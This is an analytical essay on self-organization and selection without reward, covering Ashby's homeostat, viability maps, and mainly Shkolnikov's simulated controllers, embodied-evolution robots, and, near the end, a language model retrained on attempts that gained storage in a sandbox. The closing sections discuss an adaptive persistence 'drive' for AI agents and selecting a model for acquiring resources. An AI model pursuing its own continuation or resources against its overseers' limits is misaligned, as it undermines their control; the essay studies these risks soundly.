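Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), published ten years after *Design for a Brain*, makes the far more general claim that every isolated system obeying fixed, determinate laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his argument that systems in general go to equilibrium, and that most of their states are not equilibria. A system therefore goes from a larger number of states to a smaller number. Ashby calls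 this selection because the system rejects some states "by leaving them" and keeps another "by sticking to it".

On this view, the homeostat is just another system going to equilibrium. It follows one unchanging rule until it comes to rest, provided we count the switch positions among its variables. It seems to change its own rules only if we track the magnets alone.

Two toy systems, each with eight states numbered 0 to 7, show what the argument requires. In the first, the next state is twice the current one, less 8 if the result is 8 or more. Starting from 3, the system goes to 6, then 4, then 0, where it stays. Every other starting state also leads to 0 within three steps. In the second, the next state is one higher, and 7 leads back to 0. This system is just as determinate, but it cycles through all eight states for ever, so none is eliminated. The difference is that only the first rule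 sends different states to the same next state.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the physical version of this objection in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which conserve energy, can wander over almost all of their possible states without settling anywhere. Shalizi would like to redo Ashby's theory in modern terms, with "attractor" in place of "equilibrium". The argument would then hold for a thermostat that never stops oscillating, but not for the second toy system or Shalizi's chaotic ones, which never narrow down the states they visit.

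A system that has attractors will end up in one if it starts within range. This is more than the tautology that stable states are stable, but it falls well short of showing adaptation. A dead animal cooling to room temperature also approaches an equilibrium, and in Ashby's sense it selects that temperature. In the second edition of *Design for a Brain*, which Shalizi quotes, Ashby adds that the parts of a stable subsystem will be "co-ordinated in their defence against disturbance". That is true of a bacterium, but a grain of quartz resists disturbance simply by being hard, and the argument from equilibrium gives no reason to expect co-ordinated defence rather than hardness.

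### Starting states that die and starting states that survive

An organism can also die on its way to a state in which it would have been safe. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) developed a method for determining when this happens. They describe an agent and its surroundings with differential equations that apply only inside the agent's viability region. The agent dies if it reaches the region's boundary while still moving outwards, and the model then drops the agent's variables. They call a starting state "transiently viable" if it leads to death after a finite time, and "asymptotically viable" if the agent never dies. In the latter case, the agent normally settles into an attractor inside the region.

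Suppose the water temperature in a fish tank swings above and below the thermostat's setting, with each swing half as large as the last. The thermostat fails if the temperature goes more than 3 degrees above the setting or more than 1 degree below it. If the temperature starts out momentarily steady at 1.5 degrees above the setting, it falls to 0.75 below, swings back and eventually settles. If it starts at 2.5 above, it falls towards 1.25 below, and the thermostat fails once the temperature passes 1 below. An ordinary stability analysis would treat the two cases alike, because without the limits both would end at the setting.

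The start at exactly 2 degrees above lies on the dividing line, because from there the water just touches the lower limit and turns back. McShaffrey and Beer call the point of contact a mortality point. Running the equations backwards from it traces a "mortality manifold", which separates the starting states that die from those that survive. The manifold is a curve in a system with two variables and a surface or its higher-dimensional equivalent in systems with more. Together with the usual boundaries between attractors, these manifolds give a complete map of which states in the viability region lead to survival and which lead to death. When several agents interact, the map must also show which agent dies first, because a death changes the conditions for the others.

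Ashby had drawn a case like this in his illustration of four successive settings. The third setting has a resting state inside the limits, but the machine happens to be on a path that leads outside them, so it loses that setting too. Whether a setting lasts therefore depends partly on the machine's state when it gets that setting. The 2026 method maps what happens to an agent with fixed equations and does not explain where good controllers come from. But it suggests that if the members of a population start from scattered states, selection would favour those with more safe starting states, because they will tend to last longer even if all the members have the same attractor.

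### Whether the homeostat is passive

The homeostat changes its settings only when something pushes it past a limit. Franchi (2013), in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?*, takes Ashby to believe that this kind of adaptation to the environment governs every aspect of life. Life would then be "heteronomous", or ruled from outside, which contradicts most Western philosophy. Franchi simulated the homeostat and reports that the results support a slightly weaker version of Ashby's claims about its ability to adapt.

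In *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, Egbert replies that living things have to be active to stay within their limits. He also thinks that Ashby was studying adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it, and that the homeostat therefore neither supports nor undermines the idea that organisms are autonomous. Another reply, *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013), distinguishes the steadiness of the variables from the organism's activity in keeping them steady. A third, *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, accepts Franchi's reading of Ashby but rejects the accompanying theory of life, arguing that living beings actively pursue goals.

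Part of the disagreement is about which edition of Ashby's *Design for a Brain* to rely on. *Interpreting Ashby* argues that Franchi's interpretation fits the second edition, while the first allows the opposite one. The preface to the first edition supports this, since Ashby says there that stability would mean little in an inert system, but that in one as active as the brain it implies self-preservation "through active and complex behaviour".

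Egbert seems right about cells and Franchi about the homeostat. If someone switches the homeostat off while its magnets are at the centre, they can stay there, within their limits. A cell that stops working soon leaves its viability region, because it needs a constant supply of energy and materials to hold itself together. So selection for persistence gives active controllers an advantage over idle ones only where doing nothing is dangerous. Spinning on the spot was good enough for Battle's robot because doing nothing was not dangerous for it.

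### Order without a controller

Driven physical systems can also settle into orderly behaviour without limits or feedback controllers. In *Low rattling* (*Science*, 2021), Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues put three small robots inside a ring. Each robot had two arms that flapped in a set pattern. A robot on its own did not travel, but when robots touched, their arms pushed one another around. Although nobody had programmed the robots to coordinate, the group spent much of its time in a few orderly "dances" when the arms flapped in a regular pattern. Different flapping patterns produced different dances, and adding randomness to the flapping made the group less orderly.

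The paper's explanation is that the group lingers in the configurations that its own driving disturbs least. "Rattling", written R, measures how strongly the driving jostles the group at random when it is in a given configuration q. The predicted share of time that the group spends there is

p(q) ∝ e^(−γR(q))

where γ is a constant of order one. The basic idea doesn't need the formula. If a system enters two configurations equally often, but leaves one of them on every second step and the other on one step in a hundred, it will spend fifty times as long in the second.

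The homeostat's switches come to rest for much the same reason, since they step until they reach a position where nothing moves them on. Unlike a low-rattling dance, a successful setting is a working feedback circuit, so if someone pushes a magnet aside, the currents drive it straight back to the centre. When someone breaks up the robots' dance, the theory predicts that they will jostle more or less at random until they happen to fall into an orderly pattern again.

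## An experiment with twenty-parameter controllers and no delivered reward

Shkolnikov's *Artificial Id*, a preprint of September 2026, simulates a population of controllers, whereas the homeostat is a single machine. Each controller senses its surroundings, moves a body and expires sooner if the body is in the wrong place. The experiment combines unequal lifetimes, inheritance and new variation, and delivers no reward.

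### The dish and the clock

In the simulation, a body moves around a dish that contains food. A controller steers the body until its clock runs out. The clock drains twenty times more slowly in the area near the food, called the sustaining region, than elsewhere. When a controller expires, the program picks a survivor at random, makes a mutated copy of it and puts the copy in charge of the same body, which keeps its position and motion. Each run follows 2,048 lineages of controllers for 100 lifetimes. Shkolnikov did three runs, each with a different random seed, which fixes the sequence of chance events.

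This program never compares two survivors, whereas many evolutionary algorithms score every candidate and copy the best ones.

The clock determines how much a controller gains by staying near food. If it spends a share f of its time in the sustaining region, its clock drains on average at

(1 − f) + f/20 = 1 − 0.95f

times the normal rate. It therefore lasts 1/(1 − 0.95f) times as long as a controller that never gets near food. Spending a tenth of the time there makes it last about 10 per cent longer, spending half the time there makes it last nearly twice as long, and never leaving makes it last twenty times as long. So although the clock gives a twentyfold advantage to a perfect controller, a bad one that becomes slightly less bad gains very little.

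Keeping the same body also affects what selection favours. Clocks drain mostly outside the sustaining region, so most controllers expire there. If a population spends 74 per cent of its time near food, about seven in eight replacements still happen elsewhere. A new controller therefore usually starts away from food, where its predecessor failed, and needs to reach food as well as stay near it. Keeping the body also makes each controller's lifetime depend partly on luck, because a poor controller that takes over a well-placed body will last longer than it otherwise would.

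### Twenty parameters and some help

The controller is linear. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and uses the totals to push the body. Its inputs include a local signal for the direction of the food and information about the body's own motion. For example, if the food is 30 degrees to the right, the signal reads +30, and with a weight of 0.1 it contributes a push of 3 units to the right. Food 30 degrees to the left would contribute an equal push to the left. A constant term can add a push that doesn't depend on any sensor.

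Such a controller has twenty parameters and can only add up weighted inputs, so it can't reason or plan. Shkolnikov chose it for this reason. If a population of large neural networks had learned to find food, it would be harder to tell how much of the result came from selection for persistence and how much from abilities the networks already had.

The simulation moves the body by adding the controller's push to a separate guidance force, which is based on a coarse estimate of where the food is. This follows a robotics method that *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) describes, in which a robot's action is the sum of the outputs of a human-designed controller and a learned one. The designed controller handles what conventional control does well, and the learned one handles complications such as friction and contact. In the robotics method, reinforcement learning trains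 the learned controller to maximise a reward. Shkolnikov's simulation adds the two forces in the same way but gives the controller no reward.

Someone built the guidance force to help the body towards food, which matters for the question of goals because the controllers did not have to discover from nothing that moving towards food is useful. They had to produce pushes that worked well with a force that already pointed in roughly the right direction, at least when its estimate was up to date.

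### World 1: a push that ignores every sensor

In World 1, the first version of the dish, the controllers that spread did not use their sensors. They applied a constant backward push, which kept the body near food because the guidance force supplied the direction. Controllers that steered by their sensors could have done better, but they did not replace the ones that pushed constantly.

Shkolnikov explains that selection favoured the push because it "prolonged persistence more effectively". A better controller was possible, so this can be true only relative to the other variants in the population. Perhaps the population never reached the better controller because a constant push requires very little to be right, whereas steering requires several weights to have suitable values together. Once the push is common, a half-formed steering controller has to outlast controllers that push, not just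 random ones. The route from the push to good steering may therefore have lacked the intermediate improvements that cumulative selection requires.

Simulated evolution often produces solutions that its designers didn't expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes solutions that exploit bugs and small flaws in simulated physics. When Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim, for example, some of the results relied on physics that his simulator handled badly. Such exploits can help researchers find errors that nobody had noticed.

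In World 1, the backward push was good enough to last, as spinning was for Battle's robot. The part that Shkolnikov designed produced all the responsiveness to the food's position, although an observer who saw only the bodies staying near food might think that the controllers were tracking it. World 1 is therefore good evidence that selection without reward can raise survival, but it gives no reason to think that the selected controllers have goals.

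### World 2: steering by the food signal

Shkolnikov then redesigned the dish so that the guidance force would no longer be enough. In World 2, the food can move while the guidance force still relies on an old estimate of its position. A body that follows the guidance may miss the food, but the controller's own signal still gives the food's direction.

The main measure is occupancy, the share of time that a population spends inside the sustaining region. The right-hand column of the table gives the average lifetime for each occupancy, calculated with the clock formula.

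| Controllers in World 2 | Occupancy | Average lifetime (1 = never near food) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.034 | 1.03 |
| Best blind constant push | 0.405 | 1.6 |
| Hand-built controller with sensors | 0.674 | 2.8 |
| Selected population, lowest run | 0.684 | 2.9 |
| Selected population, middle run | 0.740 | 3.4 |
| Selected population, highest run | 0.856 | 5.4 |

A linear controller that ignores its sensors can only produce a constant push, and the best constant push gives an occupancy of 0.405. Any population with a higher occupancy must therefore contain controllers that use some sensor. All three selected populations were far above 0.405, which rules out a repeat of World 1.

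The same comparison limits how much of the result the guidance force can explain. A constant push of zero would leave the guidance to move the body by itself, and no constant push did better than 0.405. So the guidance alone could have produced an occupancy of 0.405 at most, and perhaps a good deal less. (The starting value of 0.034 is a worse guide, because random controllers may push against the guidance.)

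Shkolnikov removed inputs to find out which information the selected controllers used. Occupancy fell sharply without the food-direction signal, and also without any sensory inputs. This shows that the weights the controllers had acquired for the signal affected their behaviour.

The hand-built controller shows what a sensible design can achieve with the same sensors, though someone else might have built a better one. In the lowest run, the selected population beat it by only 0.01. Selection seems to have produced controllers about as good as a competent hand-built one in two of the runs and clearly better in the third.

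### Switching selection off

A population of copying, mutating controllers will change even if nothing favours one variant over another. Shkolnikov therefore ran controls in which a controller's lifetime did not depend on food. In these controls, copying and mutation did not raise occupancy to the level of the best blind push, even with the help of the guidance force.

Researchers in artificial life have long used controls of this type. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes the "neutral shadow model", which should be as similar as possible to the original system but with all selection turned off. In Ecolab, a simulation of interacting species, the shadow version randomly shuffles the changes in population size among the species.

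An experiment in Polyworld, a simulated world whose agents have neural networks and can eat, mate and fight, shows why such a control is worth running. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, first ran the world normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then ran it again with births and deaths at the same times, but chose at random which agents became parents and which died. They did this for ten pairs of runs and measured the complexity of the agents' neural activity.

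Complexity rose both with selection and with random drift. For about the first 4,000 time steps it rose faster with selection, but then it levelled off, and by about step 7,000 the randomly drifting populations had become more complex than the selected ones. They remained so until the end at step 30,000. Without the drifting populations for comparison, Yaeger and colleagues might have credited selection with the whole increase. Selection first sped up the increase and then limited it, probably because most changes to a good enough solution made it worse.

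Shkolnikov's control did not show a comparable rise, so drift is not a good explanation for the occupancies in World 2. The control does not show whether selection had to be cumulative, because a few of the original random controllers may already have been good at holding the state. The average occupancy at the start was 0.034, which is what it would be if 100 of the 2,048 controllers had an occupancy of 0.7 and the rest had zero. Copying those 100 without any mutation would then be enough to fill the population with good controllers. World 3 provides more evidence on this question because the old solution stopped working there.

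### World 3: the food signal reverses

After the population in World 2 had settled on a way of steering, Shkolnikov reversed the food-direction signal at lifetime 50. Food on the left now produced the reading that had meant food on the right, so the old weights steered the body away from food. Everything else stayed the same, including the effect of food on the clock.

Occupancy collapsed, falling below 1 per cent in frozen populations, whose controllers no longer varied and kept steering in the obsolete way. Populations that continued to vary recovered to more than 0.405 in all three runs. As they recovered, the median weight on the food-direction signal changed sign.

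The frozen populations had the same history as the varying ones up to lifetime 50, so the comparison rules out the possibility that the existing controllers could cope with a reversed signal or that the guidance force alone would bring the bodies back to food. It also gives better evidence of cumulative selection than World 2, because the new way of steering was nearly the opposite of the one that had taken over, and it spread only where variation continued.

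A linear controller makes this problem easier, because changing the sign of a weight cancels the reversal of its signal. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.1 now pushes the body 3 units to the left when the food is 30 degrees to the right. A mutated controller with a weight of 0.05 pushes it only half as far in the wrong direction. One with a weight of zero doesn't respond to the signal, and one with −0.1 steers correctly again. Each step towards −0.1 is an improvement, so the population can make the change gradually.

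Even so, the first steps are difficult because selection among bad controllers is weak. When nearly every body is away from food, a controller that steers the wrong way slightly less strongly than the others may still almost never reach it, and one that spends 1 per cent of its time near food lasts only about 1 per cent longer than one that spends none. But failure also speeds up the supply of new variants. If occupancy falls from 0.74 to 0.01, the average clock runs more than three times as fast, so the program makes more than three times as many copies.

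### Whether the size of mutations matters

In the populations that recovered, the amount of mutation could change by inheritance. To test whether any continuing supply of mutations would have been enough, Shkolnikov also ran two controls in which the size of each mutation was fixed. One stayed near zero occupancy in all three runs, and the other reached occupancies of 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048. A continuing supply of mutations was therefore not enough, at least at these two fixed settings.

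In *Self-Adaptation in Evolving Systems*, Stephens, García Olmedo and colleagues found something similar in a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves strings of digits by scoring them, copying the better ones and introducing changes. They gave each string a few extra digits that set its own mutation rate. Once 60 per cent of the population had reached the best solution, they changed the scoring so that a different, hard-to-find solution became the best. With a fixed mutation rate of 1 per cent, the population never found it. When strings inherited their mutation rates, the average rate fell as the population settled on the first solution, rose after the scoring changed and fell again once the population found the new solution.

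The extra digits had no direct effect on a string's score. But strings with high mutation rates were more likely to have descendants that reached the new solution, and the high rates then spread along with it. Once the population had reached the solution, high rates became harmful because they damaged good copies. A similar process could explain why variation rose in Shkolnikov's populations after the reversal, without anything having to detect the change and increase mutation in response.

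Inherited mutation rates are not always better. *The Impact of Mutation Rate on the Computation Time of Evolutionary Dynamic Optimization* (2011) proves that on some changing problems, no scheme for varying the mutation rate does significantly better than a fixed rate. Shkolnikov also acknowledges that the fixed-step results vary too much between runs to rank the methods from three runs. One fixed setting passed 0.405 twice.

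### Moving the food to the other source

In a second intervention, Shkolnikov changed which of the two dots in the dish counted as food. Being near one dot had prolonged a controller's life, and now being near the other did instead. The controllers could still sense everything they had been able to sense before.

| | Occupancy in the three runs |
|---|---|
| Populations that kept varying | 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715 |
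| Frozen populations | 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 |

In the varying populations, the influence of the old food's signal weakened and that of the new food's signal grew. The worst varying population did better than the best frozen one. But the frozen populations did much better here than after the reversal, spending between 17 and 43 per cent of their time near the new food. Something other than continued adaptation must therefore account for part of the time spent there, perhaps the guidance force or steering weights that happened to suit both foods.

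Moving the food is more interesting than the reversal for the question of goals. After the reversal, the population recovered the same state by a new route, whereas after the food moved, it came to hold a different state because that state now prolonged life. Shkolnikov could therefore redirect the population's behaviour by changing what prolonged life, without sending any controller a new instruction. But the redirection worked through expiry and copying, so it doesn't show whether a controller alive at the time of the change could have made the switch itself.

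When Shkolnikov changed the strength of the body's motor or the size of the food, the existing controllers often kept working without further adaptation. One would expect this from feedback. A controller that keeps turning the body towards food will still do so if each push is a little weaker, but it can't correct for a sensor that gives the opposite direction.

### How much three runs can show

Each run has 2,048 lineages, but they all share the same world, the same draw of starting controllers and the same stream of random numbers. Shkolnikov therefore counts each run as one observation, which makes the sample size three, and says that the experiment was not designed for conventional significance tests.

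Shkolnikov's three successes in three runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 29 to 100 per cent for the method's true success rate, so the data can't confidently exclude a method that fails more often than it works. The interval comes from a formula in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language-model training that also treats the seed as the unit of replication. By the same formula, if a method fails in all of eight runs, the interval still extends up to about 37 per cent.

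The study also compares pairs of runs with a test that calculates how often equally large differences would arise if the sign of each one were random. Three pairs allow only eight combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 8, or 0.25, however large the effect. Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least six pairs. Shkolnikov used three runs, whereas *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, suggests about ten seeds just for a pilot to estimate how many the real experiment needs.

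More runs might also reveal behaviour that did not appear in the three runs. In Polyworld, three of the ten populations under selection made a late jump in complexity, apparently because new or improved behaviour had spread. Three runs chosen at random from those ten would have a 29 per cent chance of including no jump.

The large differences partly make up for this. It is hard to attribute to chance a rise from 0.034 to at least 0.684 all three times, or the gap between recovery and an occupancy below 1 per cent after the reversal. The finding that selection can produce sensor-based steering in this simulation is much more secure than any estimate of how often or how well it does so. The comparisons with the hand-built controller and between mutation methods are also much less secure.

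Two of Shkolnikov's five diagnostic checks on the search in World 2 also failed. Shkolnikov measured the occupancies separately, so these failures don't invalidate them, but they are a reason to be cautious about any detailed account of how the search reached those occupancies.

Shkolnikov is the preprint's only author and used generative AI tools to help write and debug the experiment's code, so an independent replication would be valuable. His other preprint from the same month, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), has a public repository with the code, raw records and preregistrations (plans written before data collection). A preregistration would be particularly useful for the controller experiment because he designed World 2 after seeing what happened in World 1. Changing a world that turned out not to require sensing was reasonable, but readers need to know which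 tests he had planned beforehand and whether he tried other versions of World 2 that did not work.

### What the designer supplied

The redesign also qualifies the claim that the behaviour emerged without a target. Besides choosing the favoured state, Shkolnikov gave the controllers a signal for the food's direction and supplied the guidance force. When controllers evolved that survived without using the signal, he changed the dish until using it helped them survive. Repeatedly changing the conditions of survival until the desired behaviour appears provides a good deal of outside direction, even without a reward.

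In the other preprint, which is about language models, Shkolnikov warns against treating a strategy as a model's own invention when the strategy or the objective behind it may have come from the training data or the prompt. Separating strategy from objective is also useful for the dish, where Shkolnikov set the favoured state but not the weights that maintained it. The backward push in World 1 shows that he did not control which solution selection would find. So the experiment supports the claim that the means can arise without a designer, but not that the favoured state can.

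The results come from one simulated body, one size of controller and one kind of survival condition, which always depends on where the body is. Shkolnikov says they do not establish the same kind of adaptation for a larger controller, another body or a condition unrelated to position. Hunger, for instance, would be a harder test than position, because a controller might have to leave a safe place now to survive later. A controller that computes a weighted sum of its current inputs may be unable to do this unless one of those inputs measures the body's reserves. The results also do not establish that any individual controller tries to preserve itself, since Shkolnikov attributes agency only to the continuing population and body together.

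### The proposed use in AI agents

Shkolnikov presents the experiment as a first step towards a new part for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling a language model and software tools over many steps. In current agents, hand-written software around the model usually sets the objective and controls when the agent retries or stops. The proposed "artificial id" would be a drive that learns whether to continue, stop or change course, and keeps adapting from one task to the next. An "ego", a general-purpose model, would work out how to act on it. Shkolnikov would build the drive by training a larger model with memory across many environments, rather than from mutating controllers. Permissions, records of who authorised an action and hard limits would stay outside the adaptive part, so that it could not rewrite them to last longer. He takes the backward push as a warning that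 such a drive could settle on behaviour that nobody intended. Of the nine risks he lists, he classes two as demonstrated in the dish, one as implied by its mechanism and six as untested. He has not built or tested the combined system, and a controller that learned to stay near simulated food is little evidence about whether a drive could learn when a software agent should stop working.

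## Other robots, simulated creatures and language models selected by survival

In Shkolnikov's dish, a controller could gain only by lasting longer. The program copied survivors at random, so every living controller had the same chance of leaving a copy at any moment, and one that lived twice as long as another could expect twice as many copies. More generally,

expected copies = copies per unit of time × lifetime

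A type of controller can therefore spread by being copied faster, even if it lasts no longer than the others. Most of the other experiments on selection without a score involve faster copying, longer lifetimes or both, and the behaviour that evolves depends on which.

### Robots that copy controllers when they meet

In embodied evolution, a group of robots evolves its controllers while it works, with no central computer to choose the parents. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) describe the general procedure in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*. Each robot senses and acts, measures its own performance, exchanges controllers with other robots, and occasionally replaces its controller with an altered copy of one it has received. Only measuring performance is optional. Without it, controllers still differ in how well they spread through the group.

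The mEDEA algorithm, which Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, introduced, leaves out the measurement. Each robot's controller is a neural network with 72 weights, and the robot's "genome" is the list of those weights. Every robot repeats the same steps:

1. It loads a genome and moves under its control for 400 time steps, which make up one generation.
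2. As it moves, it broadcasts the genome to any robot within a short range and stores the genomes that it receives.
3. At the end of the generation, it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored ones at random, changes the weights slightly and loads the result.
4. If it has received no genomes, it stops and waits for another robot to come by.

Each robot picks a genome from its store without comparing it with the others. If every store holds five genomes, a genome that reached eight robots leaves 8/5 = 1.6 copies on average, while one that reached two leaves 0.4. Since every robot deletes its genome after 400 steps, no genome can gain by outlasting that limit, and a robot that meets no others leaves no copies. Selection here therefore favours controllers that bring robots together.

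Bredeche and Montanier simulated 100 robots in an arena with obstacles. For the first 75 generations, the robots needed no food. Then the researchers gave each robot an energy store of up to 400 units, which drained by one unit per step, and scattered food items worth 100 units each. A robot that ran out of energy stopped moving and broadcasting and lost its genome. The researchers later refilled its energy store so that it could receive another genome. Food grew back more slowly when more robots were active. Under the researchers' formula, it could support at most 79 active robots, even with perfect sharing.

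Across 100 runs, the numbers of active robots and received genomes rose in both phases. Both numbers dropped when food became necessary, then recovered quickly, though the population died out in three runs. Before food was necessary, robots typically avoided obstacles and explored little. Afterwards they travelled long distances and, under certain conditions, drove towards food they detected. Their energy balance settled around zero, enough to keep them running. Bredeche and Montanier suggest that collecting more food might have left the robots fewer opportunities to meet.

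Food-seeking evolved without a score. Survival mattered in the second phase because a robot without energy could not keep broadcasting, but a well-fed robot that avoided the others would still have left no copies.

### Gathering at a light that gives no energy

A later experiment with mEDEA shows how far copying can move a population's behaviour away from what it needs to survive. In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues put simulated robots in an empty arena with a "sun" at one end. The robots could sense the sun's direction and distance, but it gave them no energy or other direct advantage. The sun moved to the opposite end every 50 generations.

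The researchers tried 213 combinations of population size and broadcasting range, and classified one run of each by eye:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Robots gathered near the sun | 59% |
| Robots gathered away from the sun | 8% |
| Both kinds of gathering at once | 3% |
| Other or changing behaviour | 10% |
| Extinction | 20% |

In 85 per cent of the runs with 50 or more robots, the whole population ended up going to the sun. The robots needed to meet, and the sun was a convenient place because all of them could sense it, though an observer might suppose that they needed its light. In a few runs they met at the opposite end of the arena instead.

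Shkolnikov made one area of the dish prolong life. The sun in the robot experiment was not set up to do this, so the robots' attraction to it arose from how they behaved towards one another. The researchers did, however, give the robots sensors that pointed at the sun, and they let genomes spread only when robots met. A population can apparently come to maintain a state that nobody linked to survival, if maintaining it helps genomes get copied.

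Bredeche and colleagues then repeated the experiment with up to 20 real robots, each about 7 centimetres wide, in an arena measuring 2.8 by 2.3 metres. The arena was so small that any robot could meet nearly all the others. If every genome reaches every robot, all genomes have the same chance of leaving copies and selection disappears, so the researchers had to limit each robot to storing the first 17 genomes it received. They also helped the robots by using a simpler neural network and by restarting any robot with random weights after it had been inactive for five generations.

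In the run described in most detail, 19 robots began gathering at the sun, stopped after about 400 seconds and resumed after about 800. At 1,400 seconds a researcher moved the sun. The number of active robots fell to 14, then rose to 18 as the group slowly converged on the new place. The weights linking the sun's direction to the motors stayed much the same, so the robots probably recovered by continuing to follow the sun, without needing new controllers. In the dish, by contrast, populations recovered from the reversed signal only if they kept varying. The real robots were less reliable than large simulated populations, and all these runs included periods when the group had no common behaviour.

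### What the layout of the food decides

Researchers who set no score still have to decide how much food there is and where it goes. Steyven, Hart and Paechter, in *Understanding Environmental Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm*, varied the number of food tokens from 0 to 1,300 and the energy in each from 0 to 1,400 units. They used a version of mEDEA in which each robot compares its energy balance with those of its neighbours and broadcasts the resulting score with its genome, and receiving robots favour genomes with higher scores. The study therefore tests the effect of the environment and doesn't add evidence that behaviour can evolve without a delivered reward.

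When both numbers were low, the population died out within a few generations. Most of the initial random controllers only made their robots spin, so robots without food nearby starved before better controllers could evolve. When both numbers were high, robots gathered more energy than they spent. There were two regions between these extremes: a poor region, where some robots survived but spent more energy than they found, and a narrow band, where robots found as much energy as they spent.

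Robots evolved different behaviour in arenas with the same total energy. An arena with 200 tokens worth 1,150 units each contains as much energy as one with 1,150 tokens worth 200 each, and both put the robots in the balanced band. But with 100 robots, the median age was 667 steps in the first arena and 1,059 in the second. The robots also broadcast about 21 times for every distinct genome they received in the first arena, and about 15 times in the second. Steyven and colleagues think robots in the first arena kept meeting the same neighbours because they travelled in small groups towards the same few tokens. This explanation is tentative, because they ran each setting only five times and did not measure the groups directly.

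Robots were under little pressure to search well where food was plentiful. Steyven and colleagues therefore recommend running experiments in the balanced band, where robots can survive but still benefit from improving. An experimenter who follows this advice directs evolution without scoring the robots. Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen (2020) do this deliberately in *Beneficial Catastrophes*, using only environmental variables to direct the evolution of artificial creatures.

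### Creatures whose controllers regulate reproduction

In the robot experiments, the rules determined when a controller would be replaced. In a simulated ecosystem, this can depend more on what the creatures do. In Polyworld, for instance, they can eat, mate and fight, but the designer listed these actions in advance. In *Evolving Morphological and Behavioral Diversity Without Predefined Behavior Primitives*, Pichler and Cañamero gave their creatures only movement and investment in reproduction, to find out whether behaviour such as foraging would evolve from simpler parts.

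Each creature is a disc with sensors, small jets around its edge and a neural network that connects the sensors to the jets. Mutations can change the disc's size and solidity, and add or remove sensors, jets and connections. A creature uses energy to maintain its body and network and to move, loses energy when collisions damage it, and dies when its energy runs out. One output of its network moves energy from its life store into a reproductive store. When the reproductive store reaches a threshold, an imperfect copy of the creature appears nearby.

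Every creature in this world eventually dies, if only by chance, so a lineage must reproduce to persist. Reproduction shortens the parent's expected life, because it uses energy and creates a nearby competitor. Selection for individual longevity alone would therefore be expected to reduce investment in reproduction to zero. In the populations that sustained themselves, no creatures invested at a constant rate. Most invested when energy was available and held back otherwise.

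Random creatures usually died without reproducing. The program therefore added a new random creature whenever the population fell below 15, and in 76 of 85 runs one of them eventually founded a population that could sustain itself. Pichler and Cañamero let these populations evolve for 500 generations and found four strategies:

- Drifters could change their speed but not their direction, and slowed down or stopped where there was food.
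- Foragers turned towards food and tried to stay on it.
- Avoiders steered away from obstacles but had no sensors for food around them. They stopped or circled once their own energy had risen above a threshold.
- All-rounders both approached food and avoided obstacles.

The drifters illustrate the difference between lasting and copying. They lived for a comparatively short time but formed the largest populations, so a prediction based on lifetimes alone would have been wrong. The avoiders, which appeared in only three runs, responded to their own energy level. They therefore went on waiting or circling after the food had disappeared, until their energy fell below the threshold again. An observer could easily have mistaken this behaviour for a response to the food itself.

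No successful population relied on a constant output, unlike the controllers in Shkolnikov's World 1. This is probably because no guidance force steered the creatures and because the program moved food sources at random. The researchers had the food move to encourage active foraging, and they adjusted the energy costs by trial and error until each had a noticeable effect without preventing evolution. In a different world, crowded with obstacles and food, some creatures evolved to sit still until food appeared within range. Again, the researchers prescribed no behaviour, but the world they built favoured some kinds of behaviour.

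### Telling selection from drift

The neutral shadow control, which Yaeger and colleagues used in Polyworld, comes from Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's work on artificial life. It repeats a run's schedule of births and deaths but picks the parents and the individuals that die at random. This shows whether a trait would have spread without selection, but not whether the population would have survived, because the schedule comes from a population that did survive.

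Pichler and Cañamero do not report a shadow run, which would matter more for some of their findings than for others. The creatures within each population were much alike, but they would probably have shown some resemblance anyway because they all descended from a single founder. Many had also accumulated jets that they used badly or not at all, as might happen under drift. Drift is a harder explanation to defend for why obstacle avoidance and solid bodies tended to occur together in separate populations. Solidity raised a creature's energy capacity but made collisions more harmful, so the combination makes sense under selection.

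A program that keeps adding random creatures until one can sustain a population finds its founders by filtering random candidates. In many runs, the first sustained population already consisted of creatures resembling drifters. Pichler and Cañamero say that even drifting took a fair amount of adaptation to tune, but cumulative selection may have contributed less in those runs than in the ones that produced all-rounders.

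A neutral version of mEDEA would be easy to make by extending the broadcasting range to the whole arena and having the robots store every genome. They would then all choose from nearly the same list, and only drift would remain. Bredeche and Montanier used another check, which they called a battle. They took one genome from each of ten generations, copied each into ten robots and switched off mutation. After 100 generations in which the robots picked genomes at random, they counted the copies of each genome.

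Under drift alone, each genome would end up with a tenth of the robots on average, whichever generation it came from. In over 1,000 battles, genomes from later generations spread better than early ones, whether or not the robots needed food. This is good evidence that the robots had evolved to spread their genomes, although the battles do not show which part of their behaviour made the difference.

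### A language model retrained on its successful attempts

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, applied a related idea to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model worked in a sandbox of simulated computer systems and wrote code to gain storage space. A program ran the code, measured the change in available space and kept the attempt for training only if the space had increased. Once the researchers had 4,500 rows of data, they added 500 rows of older material to limit forgetting and retrained the original model on the combined data. The new version then produced the next batch.

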